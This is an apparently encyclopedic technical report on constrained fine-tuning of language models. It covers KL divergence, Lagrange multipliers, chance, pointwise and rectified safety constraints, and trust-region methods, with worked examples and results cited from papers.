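# Constrained fine-tuning of language models with trust regions and linear safety constraints

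## What constrained fine-tuning tries to achieve

Constrained fine-tuning is a family of methods for training an existing language model further. These methods aim to improve the model on one measure, usually a helpfulness score, while keeping a second measure, usually a safety score, within a limit the developer sets beforehand. Most of them also keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. They take their mathematics from constrained optimisation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), and they differ mainly in when and how they apply the safety limit during training.

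Suppose a developer's model declines 95% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a fixed test set. Users find the model unhelpful, so the developer fine-tunes it on a helpfulness score. The developer will accept a lower refusal rate, but not one below 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce this minimum, so the developer can only train the model, test it, and discard it if the rate comes out at, say, 84%. Constrained fine-tuning makes the 90% minimum part of the training problem.

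Such losses do happen. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model whose developers release each stage of training. An automated judge marked 4.8% of the model's answers to a set of harmful requests as unsafe after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and 9.8% at the last reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The stages differ in both data and objective, so the comparison can't show what caused the increase.

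Harmless training data can also make a model less safe. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass over Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score well above its earlier level, to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, without any attempt to trick the model. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) suggests this happens because the weight changes that help with a task, even maths or code, mostly point against those that keep the model safe. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers leaves safety unchanged, on the main assumption that whether an answer succeeds is statistically independent of whether it is safe. This assumption is plausible for arithmetic but unlikely to hold for a helpfulness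 score, since a full answer to a harmful request can look very helpful.

### Policy, reward, cost and divergence

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y at random, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is thus a *policy*, written π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response given the prompt. Ding (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, counts about 10^108 possible responses of only 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,000. That is too many to sum over, so developers estimate every average below from samples.

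Each response gets two scores, a *reward* r(x,y) to raise and a *cost* c(x,y) to keep under a limit. In the developer's case, the cost is 1 when the model fails to refuse a harmful request and 0 when it refuses. The *refusal rate*, the share of the stated requests that the model declines, is one minus the average cost, so a 90% floor on refusals is a ceiling of 0.10 on the expected cost. The cost can be defined differently. For example, Latif and colleagues count a response as unsafe only if it gives substantive help towards the harm. A vague answer that neither refuses nor helps is therefore unsafe by the developer's definition but not by theirs. A cost on harmful requests also doesn't measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests. A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate, and only the reward or a second cost could penalize it.

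The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy as it stood when the run began. The usual measure of distance from it is the *KL divergence*, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order of the arguments. Suppose the reference model refuses a request with probability 0.95 and the trained model refuses it with probability 0.90, and consider only whether each model refuses. With the trained model as the first argument, the divergence is 0.90·log(0.90/0.95) + 0.10·log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.021 nats. Swapping the arguments gives about 0.017 nats.

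The gap between the two directions can be much wider. Suppose the reference model declines a request in two wordings, each half the time, and the trained model uses only one of them. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite, because the trained model gives zero probability to a wording the reference uses half the time. KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the trained model produces text that the reference rarely would, and KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the trained model has stopped producing text that the reference did.

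Papers differ in which model they put first in the KL divergence. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the trained model first, as most work on language models does. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the base model first, because the divergence then equals the loss of log-likelihood on the right answers if the base model was exactly right to begin with. For a very small change u in the weights, both versions reduce to ½uᵀFu, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the response probabilities are to weight changes in each direction. Over a whole training run, the two versions can give different values.

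The KL divergence between two distributions over responses also depends on response length. By the chain rule in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A divergence of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over a 500-token response, so a reported KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

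### The standard problem

With these pieces the developer's wish becomes

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, d is the limit on the cost (here 0.10), and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) credits this form to Safe RLHF, a 2024 method that learns the reward from human judgements of helpfulness and the cost from separate judgements of harm. Huang and colleagues write the limit relative to the reference model, in this case "at most five points below it", and show that the two versions are equivalent.

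The problem comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. In these processes, an agent acts over many steps and must maximise its expected reward while keeping the expected values of certain other quantities under limits. Linear programming solves small, fully known cases, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) applied the same formulation to neural networks that control simulated robots. Fine-tuning on single responses is simpler because, as Ding points out, it has no transition dynamics, meaning that no further state follows from the model's answer.

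β and d work differently. The developer knows in advance what d = 0.10 demands, whereas the distance that a given β permits comes to light only after training. The KL term also has a separate job. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model learned to score, where the scores deserve some trust.

A KL limit can protect the refusal rate without a cost constraint, but only if it is very tight. Latif and colleagues derive a bound from Pinsker's inequality, which says that if the expected divergence per response is at most κ, the average of any yes-or-no label can shift by at most √(κ/2). Ruling out a fall of more than five percentage points this way requires κ of 0.005 nats or less. At 1 nat, the bound allows a shift of 71 points, which is too loose to be useful. The bound also applies only to the prompts and context used to measure the divergence. In one of their training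 runs, the measured divergences were very small, but every prompt began with a safety instruction, so the bound doesn't limit how much responses changed for users who chat without that instruction.

A policy is *feasible* if it satisfies all the constraints. The developer's starting model, at 95%, is feasible with five points to spare. If a refusal floor is the only constraint, a feasible policy nearly always exists, because a policy that refuses everything satisfies it. There may be no feasible policy if there is also a ceiling on over-refusal, or if the search is confined to policies near a model that already violates a constraint. For their theory, Huang and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is slightly stronger than assuming that a feasible policy exists.

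A *Lagrange multiplier* turns the limit into a penalty. Training maximises r − λ·c instead of the reward r alone, where λ ≥ 0 is the weight on the cost c, and the algorithm adjusts λ during training. If the refusal rate drops to 87%, the expected cost is 0.13, which exceeds the limit by 0.03, and λ rises in proportion to the excess. If the rate is 94%, the expected cost is below the limit and λ falls, though never below zero. In well-behaved cases, λ settles at a value where the limit is just met, or at zero if the limit doesn't restrict training. The settled value is roughly how much the objective would improve per unit increase in the limit d.

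### Three meanings of "linear"

Papers on this subject describe their safety constraints as linear in three senses, and the differences decide what each constraint can promise.

The expected cost is the sum of each response's probability times its cost, so it is exactly linear in the response probabilities. If one policy fails to refuse 4% of the time and another 12%, a policy that flips a fair coin between them for each request fails exactly 8% of the time. This linearity and the convexity of the KL term make the standard problem convex in the policy. Ding concludes that, given strict feasibility, the version with a multiplier has the same optimal value as the version with the limit. However, developers adjust the model's weights, and averaging the weights of the same two models could give almost any failure rate. The problem is non-convex in the weights, and the equivalence no longer holds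 exactly. Ding bounds the remaining gap by how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy.

The second sense is an approximation in the weights. Let C(θ) be the expected cost at weights θ, and b its gradient at the current weights θ_k. Achiam and colleagues replace the true constraint by

C(θ_k) + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ d

This *linearised constraint* is easy to solve and is accurate to first order, meaning that its error shrinks faster than the step does. It can still be wrong for any particular step. An update predicted to give a 9% failure rate may actually give 11%, because the failure rate does not change linearly with the model's parameters and because b is estimated from a sample of responses.

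Other methods impose a fixed linear restriction on the weight update. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies each update by a projection matrix, so that what remains has almost no effect on a layer's outputs for a sample of harmful prompts. GuardSpace, the method of *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), similarly restricts the updates of small add-on matrices (adapters). *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead trains for safety while protecting general abilities. The projection guarantees that the update lies in the permitted subspace, but it does not directly constrain the refusal rate. That such an update keeps the model safe is an assumption that has to be tested empirically.

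Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can preserve safety by avoiding a few directions. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that the safety gradient occupies only a few directions, as such methods require. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the main directions of helpful and harmful updates overlap heavily, and concluded that no separate safety subspace exists to protect. Springer and colleagues accept that there are sensitive directions but argue that training drifts into them anyway, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of an update that starts out perpendicular to them. Under their conditions, the safety loss early in training grows at least with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training can multiply the loss by sixteen. This is a stronger objection to methods that compute the subspace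 once and never revise it than to methods that measure the expected harm to safety again at every update.

### Trust region and divergence budget

Two limits on how far the policy moves are easy to confuse because both usually bound a KL divergence. A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the current one for local approximations, such as the linearised constraint, to be reliable in one update. Achiam and colleagues write it as KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ, where π_k is the policy at update k, so the region moves with the policy. *TROLL* (2025) centres it on the policy that generated the current batch of responses. A *divergence budget* limits the distance from a fixed reference model over the whole run, KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε. The term comes from *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), which gives risky examples a smaller budget than harmless ones.

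Writers use the term "trust region" loosely. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the β term as a trust-region penalty, and Springer and colleagues speak of a trust region around the base model. Both descriptions concern what this report calls the divergence budget.

Small steps can add up to a large total change. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, shows this with a bell curve whose mean shifts by the same vector v at every update. Each step moves the curve ‖v‖²/2 nats from its previous position, but after K steps it is K²‖v‖²/2 nats from the start. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats each, all in one direction, therefore end up 10 nats from the reference. If each step were at right angles to all the others, the total would be 0.1 nats. A trust region that only limits the size of each step cannot distinguish between these two runs.

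Some training recipes have only the per-update limit. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) examines DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that sets β to zero. DAPO's clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in one update. This still limits the divergence of each small step, but DAPO does not limit how far the final model can move from the first. With only a budget, a single large update can stay within ε and still overshoot the refusal limit, because the linearised constraint is no longer accurate at that distance.

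### Two comparisons

A single update can apply the safety constraint while computing the step or afterwards. A *joint update* maximises the reward subject to both the safety constraint and the trust region, as Achiam and colleagues do. A *projected update* first computes a step from the reward alone, then moves it to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) takes the second approach. It keeps the ordinary fine-tuning step if that step satisfies a linearised safety constraint, and otherwise changes it by the smallest amount needed to satisfy the constraint.

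The same choice applies to a whole training run. *Stepwise alignment* trains for reward and safety in separate stages, in either order, while training with a multiplier λ optimizes for both throughout. A developer who works stepwise, reward first, might see the refusal rate fall to 84%, then train it back up to 90% and lose some of the helpfulness gained in the first stage. With a multiplier, the rate may also dip below 90% during training, but λ then rises while the reward is still part of the objective.

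## Turning a safety requirement into a constraint

To turn a requirement such as "refuse at least 90% of harmful requests" into a constraint, the developer must decide which requests to count, how to score a response and where to set the limit. The form E[c(x,y)] ≤ d does not specify these choices, so two constraints with the same d can require very different behaviour.

### Prompts, scorer and limit

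The average is taken over a distribution of prompts, so a limit on it applies only to the kinds of prompts in that distribution. Suppose the developer mixes the 1,000 harmful requests with 9,000 ordinary ones and allows harmful help in 10% of all responses. A model that helps with every harmful request would meet this limit. The developer should therefore average the cost over the harmful requests alone.

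The difficulty of the prompts also matters. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) on 120 harmful prompts. Han chose prompts for which four sampled answers from the starting model included both harmful and harmless ones, because the training method learns only from such differences. A 10% limit on these borderline prompts is a different requirement from a 10% limit on typical harmful requests.

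For the scorer, the simplest choice is z(x,y) = 1 if the response declines the request and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate is then

R(π) = E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x) · z(x,y) ]

This is the average of a 0-or-1 score, so it is linear in the policy, like any expected cost. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a paper on steering a model while it generates text, adds that combining linear constraints with a KL penalty makes the problem strongly convex in the policy, so there is a single best policy.

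Nobody can label every sampled response by hand during training, so a second model has to supply the score. Safe RLHF trains its cost model on pairs of responses. Annotators mark which response in each pair is more harmful and label each one safe or unsafe. The model's scores can be positive or negative, and zero is meant to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The average score is still linear in the policy, but it is not a rate, so a developer cannot tell from an average cost of −10 what share of requests the model refuses.

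The zero point can also be wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the pressure to rank responses can push a harmless one above zero just because the others were safer, since five responses to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. They had a model trained with Safe RLHF answer 1,000 prompts from their own dataset, and human experts confirmed at least 714 of the answers as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 answers, of which the experts confirmed 86 as safe, so it rejected at least 628 safe answers. In one of their examples, it rejected a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

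Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it accepted 786 of the same answers, 72 of them unsafe. The gap between the classifier and the cost model also appeared on XSTest, an external set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. The external test matters because a classifier may do well on prompts from its makers' own collection. On the Safe RLHF model's answers, the classifier scored 0.91 and the cost model 0.07, compared with 0.89 for human judgement.

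The limit can be absolute, E_π[c] ≤ d, or relative to the reference model, E_π[c] ≤ E_ref[c] + δ. Huang and colleagues showed that the two forms are equivalent, but only if the scores are right. If the scorer overstates every policy's cost by the same amount b, an absolute limit of d holds the true cost to d − b, while in the relative form b appears on both sides and cancels. The error doesn't cancel if it changes with the policy. In Han's runs, the scorer's error on refusals stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout, but its error on harmful help changed with the policy. A relative limit also allows the reference model's faults. If the reference refuses only 60% of harmful requests, an allowance of five percentage points lets the tuned model refuse only 55%.

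### Why one limit is not enough

Since a model that refuses everything satisfies any floor on refusals, something else has to limit over-refusal. If only the reward does so, the amount of over-refusal depends on how the developer happened to weight it. A second constraint states the limit directly:

maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E_{x∈H}[h(x,y)] ≤ ε_h and E_{x∈B}[z(x,y)] ≤ ε_r

H is a set of harmful prompts and B is a set of benign ones. h is 1 if the response gives real help with the harm, and z is 1 if the response refuses. Han uses this form with both budgets at 0.10. The first budget limits harmful help but does not require refusal, so a safe and informative answer to a harmful request does not count against it.

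Han's base model shows why the second budget matters. With an instruction to decline harmful requests and no further training, it gave harmful help on only 5.0% of 1,037 adversarial prompts, but it also refused 25 of 100 benign queries that looked risky.

Sometimes no available policy satisfies both budgets. Suppose a response to a harmful prompt counts as harmful unless it is a refusal, and the model cannot distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. It then refuses both kinds with the same probability ρ. The budgets require 1 − ρ ≤ 0.10 and ρ ≤ 0.10, and no value of ρ satisfies both. The better the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the tighter the budgets can be.

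### When the scorer reports the wrong rate

Han tested this formulation on Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above their group's average. A frozen 4-billion-parameter open model scored each response by estimating the probabilities that it gave harmful help or refused. Each budget had its own Lagrange multiplier. The budgets barely worked in this setup, for two separate reasons.

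The first was that the scorer overestimated refusals. Its average refusal probability on benign prompts was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02, an error b of +0.16. Han proves that if a multiplier settles between zero and its cap, the true rate settles at ε − b. Here that is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which is impossible for a rate. The refusal multiplier therefore kept climbing, to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model was refusing only about 2% of benign queries. This unnecessary pressure against refusing made the harm budget harder to meet.

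To check the explanation, Han took a more accurate scorer and distorted its probabilities without changing their order. Raising the probabilities to the power 0.3 inflated them, so both multipliers climbed to their cap of 10. Cubing the probabilities shrank them, so both multipliers ended at zero and harmful help stayed at 12.2%, no lower than without a budget. Both results held in all three training runs. So a scorer can rank responses well, which is what developers usually test, and still be useless for enforcing a limit.

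The second problem was that GRPO's normalisation cancelled the multiplier λ on harmful prompts. The penalised reward of response i to such a prompt is 1 − (1 + λ)p_i, where p_i is the response's probability of being harmful. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both the difference and the standard deviation are proportional to 1 + λ, so the factor cancels and the update is the same whether λ is 0 or 4. In training, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harmful help.

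Han's repair has two parts. The first is a calibration map, fitted on about 200 labelled responses per question, that corrects the level of the scorer's scores without reversing their order. Han applies the map only to the penalty and to the average compared with the budget. The base reward keeps the raw scores, because the map gives many different responses the same value and would erase differences that GRPO relies on. The second part changes the scaling, either by not dividing by the standard deviation or by standardising each objective separately before weighting it. The table shows the share of the 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts on which the model gave harmful help, averaged over three training runs.

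| Scaling of rewards within a group | No budget | Budget, raw scores | Budget, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reward standardised (standard GRPO) | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Each objective standardised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| No division by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Neither part is enough alone. With both, the model refused 4% of 100 held-out benign queries that looked risky. It refused at most 2% of a set of 400 that combined those queries with 300 safe situations from another benchmark. On HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in images and was not used in training, the rate of harmful help was 12.8%, compared with 28.9% under standard GRPO.

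The same language model labelled the calibration data and judged the final results, which could make the repair look more effective than it is. However, a map fitted on another model's labels gave 6.6% instead of 6.1%, and the methods ranked in the same order under a human annotator's labels on 200 responses. The evidence is still narrow, because it comes from a single-author preprint that relies mainly on one 2-billion-parameter model. An AI agent also wrote and ran the training and analysis code under the author's direction.

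Setting a budget also doesn't guarantee that training will meet it. With the more accurate scorer, Han tightened the budget ε_h from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to 0.05, and harmful help on held-out prompts fell from 12.0% to 7.6% and then to 6.5%. When training stopped, the training estimate was 0.09, still above the 0.05 budget.

### What an average hides

An average refusal rate can hide a serious failure even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose a model always refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and never refuses the other five. It meets a 95% floor exactly, as does a model that refuses each prompt 95% of the time. The first model helps anyone who asks one of those five prompts. The second has no prompt that it always answers, but someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

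A limit on the average of graded scores is weaker still. If the scores are never negative, Markov's inequality limits how many can be high. With an average of 0.05, for example, at most 10% of examples can exceed 0.5. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a limit on the average can guarantee essentially no more than this. If scores can be negative, as in Safe RLHF, even this guarantee disappears, because very good scores on easy prompts can offset very bad ones elsewhere.

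A common remedy is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using it to train a model on its worst α-fraction of responses rather than all of them. For a yes-or-no cost, though, CVaR over responses gives no information beyond the failure rate. Both models above have a 5% failure rate, so the worst 5% of responses are all failures for each. A constraint must evaluate each prompt separately to distinguish between them.

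### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the share of examples that go wrong by more than a set amount. Entesari and Fazlyab start from stored pairs of a harmful prompt x_i and a safe response y_i, and measure how much less likely the trained model has become to give that response:

Δ_i = log π_ref(y_i|x_i) − log π(y_i|x_i)

They then require that

(share of examples with Δ_i > τ) ≤ α

With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the probability of the safe response may fall by more than about 10% on at most one example in twenty. Unlike a refusal rate, the share of examples over this limit is not linear in the policy, because each example counts as 1 if its drop exceeds τ and 0 otherwise.

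The count also has no useful gradient, since small weight changes usually leave it the same. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace each yes-or-no count with a smoother function that is never smaller, such as max(1 + 10(Δ_i − τ), 0). Any model that meets the smoothed constraint also meets the original one on those examples, but some models that meet the original fail the smoothed version. On 100 examples, the original constraint allows five failures of any size, whereas under the smoothed version a single example with Δ_i = 0.5 contributes 5 and uses up the whole allowance.

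The method needs a separate safety dataset, and computing the additional gradient roughly doubles the time per step. The guarantee covers only the likelihood of stored responses, so a model may keep those likely and still give harmful answers that are worded differently. Entesari and Fazlyab leave scoring the model's own responses to future work. They enforce the constraint with a projected update, described in a later section.

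### Pointwise constraints

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object that a chance constraint tolerates arbitrarily large failures as long as they are rare. They put a limit on every prompt instead:

minimise E_{x∈B}[KL(π‖π_help)] subject to π(y_no|x) ≥ ε_U for every harmful x, and π(y_no|x) ≤ ε_H for every benign x

Here π_help is a helpful but unsafe model and y_no is a refusal answer. The budgets are two-sided and apply to each prompt separately. Each condition is linear in the policy, so the problem stays convex in the policy, but every training prompt now has its own constraint and multiplier.

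With so many constraints, a mislabelled or unusually hard prompt can distort the whole solution. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each constraint some slack u(x), which they penalize by β·E[u(x)²] in the objective. A large β keeps the constraints nearly strict, and reducing it improves the objective at the expense of some safety.

In the safety experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 long instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset and about 12,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts with labelled responses. They compared pointwise constraints with an average constraint, a fixed penalty and SafeDPO, which trains on pairs of responses labelled for safety. On the worst 5% of test prompts, the average violation was 0.09 with pointwise constraints, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The pointwise model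 refused every held-out harmful prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. The other methods' win rates fell by 9% at the same refusal rate.

The per-prompt constraint, though stricter, also gave a better average objective than the average constraint (0.19 against 0.38, where lower is better). Every policy that meets a limit on each prompt also meets it on average, so an exact solution of the average problem at the same limit could never have a worse objective. The gain must therefore come from the optimisation during training, from better generalisation to test prompts, or from a comparison at different limits. Hounie and colleagues attribute it to the average constraint's single multiplier penalising easy prompts too heavily.

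A separate cost model judged 96% of responses to another set of prompts harmless under strict pointwise constraints, but only 60% with slack at β = 10, although the model with slack stayed closer to π_help. The constraints apply only to the training prompts, and Hounie and colleagues give no bound for new ones, so the perfect refusal rate measured on held-out prompts does not guarantee the same rate on others.

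### Rectified costs

With a signed cost, safe responses can pay for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's response to one prompt costs −10 and its response to another costs +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, yet the second response is unsafe. They require C(x,y) ≤ 0 for every response the model can give, which is equivalent to

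E[ max{C(x,y), 0} ] ≤ 0

The inner maximum, or *rectifier*, sets every negative cost to zero before averaging, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues instead apply a rectifier after averaging, as max{E[c] − d, 0}, which still limits only the average. With a 0-or-1 cost, no cost is negative, so the inner rectifier changes nothing. It would not help the developer whose model fails on five prompts out of 100 unless the limit were also zero.

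Training can approach a limit of zero but not reach it, because a language model normally gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. No policy can go below the limit either, because a rectified cost is never negative. The usual guarantees for Lagrange multipliers require a policy that does, so they no longer apply. Peng and colleagues instead use a penalty weight that grows with each violation, up to a cap, and never falls. Their method, RePO, trains on reward alone for safe responses and on reward minus the weighted cost for unsafe ones.

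The experiments used Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate helpfulness and safety judgements. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a stepwise method, and measured the change in reward relative to the starting model.

| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
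| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safety compensation appears in the Safe RLHF rows. The Alpaca model's average cost was far below zero, yet more than 9% of its responses had costs above zero. RePO reduced that share to about 4%. On Llama3.2-3B, SACPO gained much more reward than RePO, but SACPO's average cost stayed above the limit.

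The cost model used for the third column also supplied the training signal, so the GPT-4 column is the more independent check. RePO still leads in that column, but the rates are much lower, partly because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts. The Alpaca-7B results compare RePO with models released by the other methods' developers, not with new runs under identical conditions.

### Stochastic dominance

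*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Let Q_π(q) be the q-quantile of the policy's costs, so that Q_π(0.95) marks the start of the worst 5%, and let Q_ref(q) be the same quantile for the reference model. The trained policy is safer by *first-order stochastic dominance* if Q_π(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q. For a yes-or-no cost, this only means that the policy's failure rate is no higher than the reference model's, so the stronger condition is useful only with a graded cost.

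Their method, RAD, trains with a weaker constraint:

∫₀¹ max{Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0} dq ≥ κ

The integral adds up the improvements and leaves out any deteriorations. Suppose a policy lowers costs by 20 over the best 95% of the distribution and raises them by 50 over the worst 5%. The integral is 19, which satisfies the constraint with κ = 10, even though the tail has become worse. Dominance follows only if the corresponding integral of deteriorations is zero. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and say that the deteriorations typically shrink towards zero in training, but the constraint doesn't enforce the condition.

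The developer can multiply the integrand by a weight w(q) to emphasise high costs. Weighting only the highest quantiles corresponds to CVaR, and weighting all quantiles equally corresponds to the average cost. If the cost does not rise at any quantile with positive weight, the weighted risk falls by at least κ.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with reward and cost models learned from BeaverTails, with three runs per method. They set Safe RLHF's cost limit to −10, which matches κ = 10 because the reference model's average cost was about zero. The cost model scored 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, against 55% for the reference model. The share was 97% with the CVaR weighting and about 96% with three weightings that rise smoothly towards the tail. Equal weights gave 92%, and a weighting concentrated around a single quantile gave 88%, so the form of the constraint alone did not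 produce the gain.

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answer safer than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and less safe in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The CVaR version had a safer tail, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, and its answers won less often when scored by the reward model. Three of the smoother weightings roughly matched Safe RLHF on reward.

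## Limiting how far the model moves

During training, an algorithm measures reward and cost on responses from the current model and then changes the weights. The measurements apply to the new model only if it still behaves much like the old one. So the algorithm needs a limit on how far a single update can move the model, in addition to whatever safety limit the developer has chosen.

### Why measurements go out of date

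Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability p = 0.95, and training shifts the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of p with respect to the log-odds is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If an update lowers the log-odds by 0.5, a linear estimate using this slope gives a refusal probability of 0.926, and the true value is 0.920. If an update lowers the log-odds by 2, the estimate is 0.855, but the true value is 0.720. A developer who relied on the estimate and required a refusal probability of at least 0.85 would accept the larger update, and the model would end up 13 points below the requirement.

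Sampled rewards also go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement-learning algorithms give each response an *advantage*, often its reward minus the average reward for the same prompt, and make responses with positive advantages more likely. They estimate how a changed policy π would score by reusing responses from the policy μ that generated the batch, weighting each response by its probability under π divided by its probability under μ. This works badly when π often produces responses that μ rarely produced. If 20% of π's responses are in a style that μ used once in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 responses from μ will probably contain no example of it.

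Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly what the estimate omits. Let J be the expected reward, and let r_t be the probability that π gives to token t of a response, divided by the probability that μ gave it. Then

J(π) − J(μ) = L(π) − Δ, where L(π) = E_μ[ R(x,y) · Σ_t (r_t − 1) ]

The algorithm can estimate L, called the surrogate, from the old responses. The error Δ consists of products of the changes at different tokens. Each product is tiny when the policies are close, but a 500-token response has about 125,000 pairs of tokens.

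### The trust-region problem

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, maximises the surrogate only over policies near the current one:

maximise L(π) subject to KL(μ‖π) ≤ δ

For a small weight change s, this becomes

maximise gᵀs subject to ½sᵀHs ≤ δ

where g is the gradient of the surrogate and H is the Fisher information matrix. (Earlier formulas called this matrix F. The letter H is common here because the matrix is also the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the KL divergence at the current weights.) The quantity sᵀHs has a simple meaning. Take a response from the model, estimate how much s changes its log-probability, and square the result. The average over the model's responses is sᵀHs. A limit of δ = 0.001 therefore allows a root-mean-square change of √0.002, or about 0.045, so the probability of a typical response rises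 or falls by about 4.5%.

The best step is s = √(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g)) · H⁻¹g. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the step along directions that change the model's behaviour a lot. Suppose a model has two weights with equal gradients, g = (1, 1), but behaviour is 100 times as sensitive to the first, so H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With δ = 0.005, the best step is about (0.001, 0.0995), with a predicted gain of 0.10. A step along the plain gradient can only reach about (0.01, 0.01), with a predicted gain of 0.02.

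A safety constraint adds one more inequality to this problem, as the next section explains. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10^18 entries, and Qi and colleagues note that TRPO is hard to scale because it needs second-order information. Most language-model training therefore uses substitutes that require less computation.

### Clipping the ratio

The usual substitute is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. GRPO, the method in Han's experiments, uses the same rule. For each token, PPO maximises

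min( r_t·A, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. If a token in a good response had probability 0.50, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.60. For a token in a bad response, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.40.

PPO's rule doesn't bound a divergence. Qi and colleagues compare it with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens. This distance equals half the average of |r_t − 1| over tokens drawn from μ. PPO checks |r_t − 1| only for the token the model produced, which is a single-sample estimate of that average.

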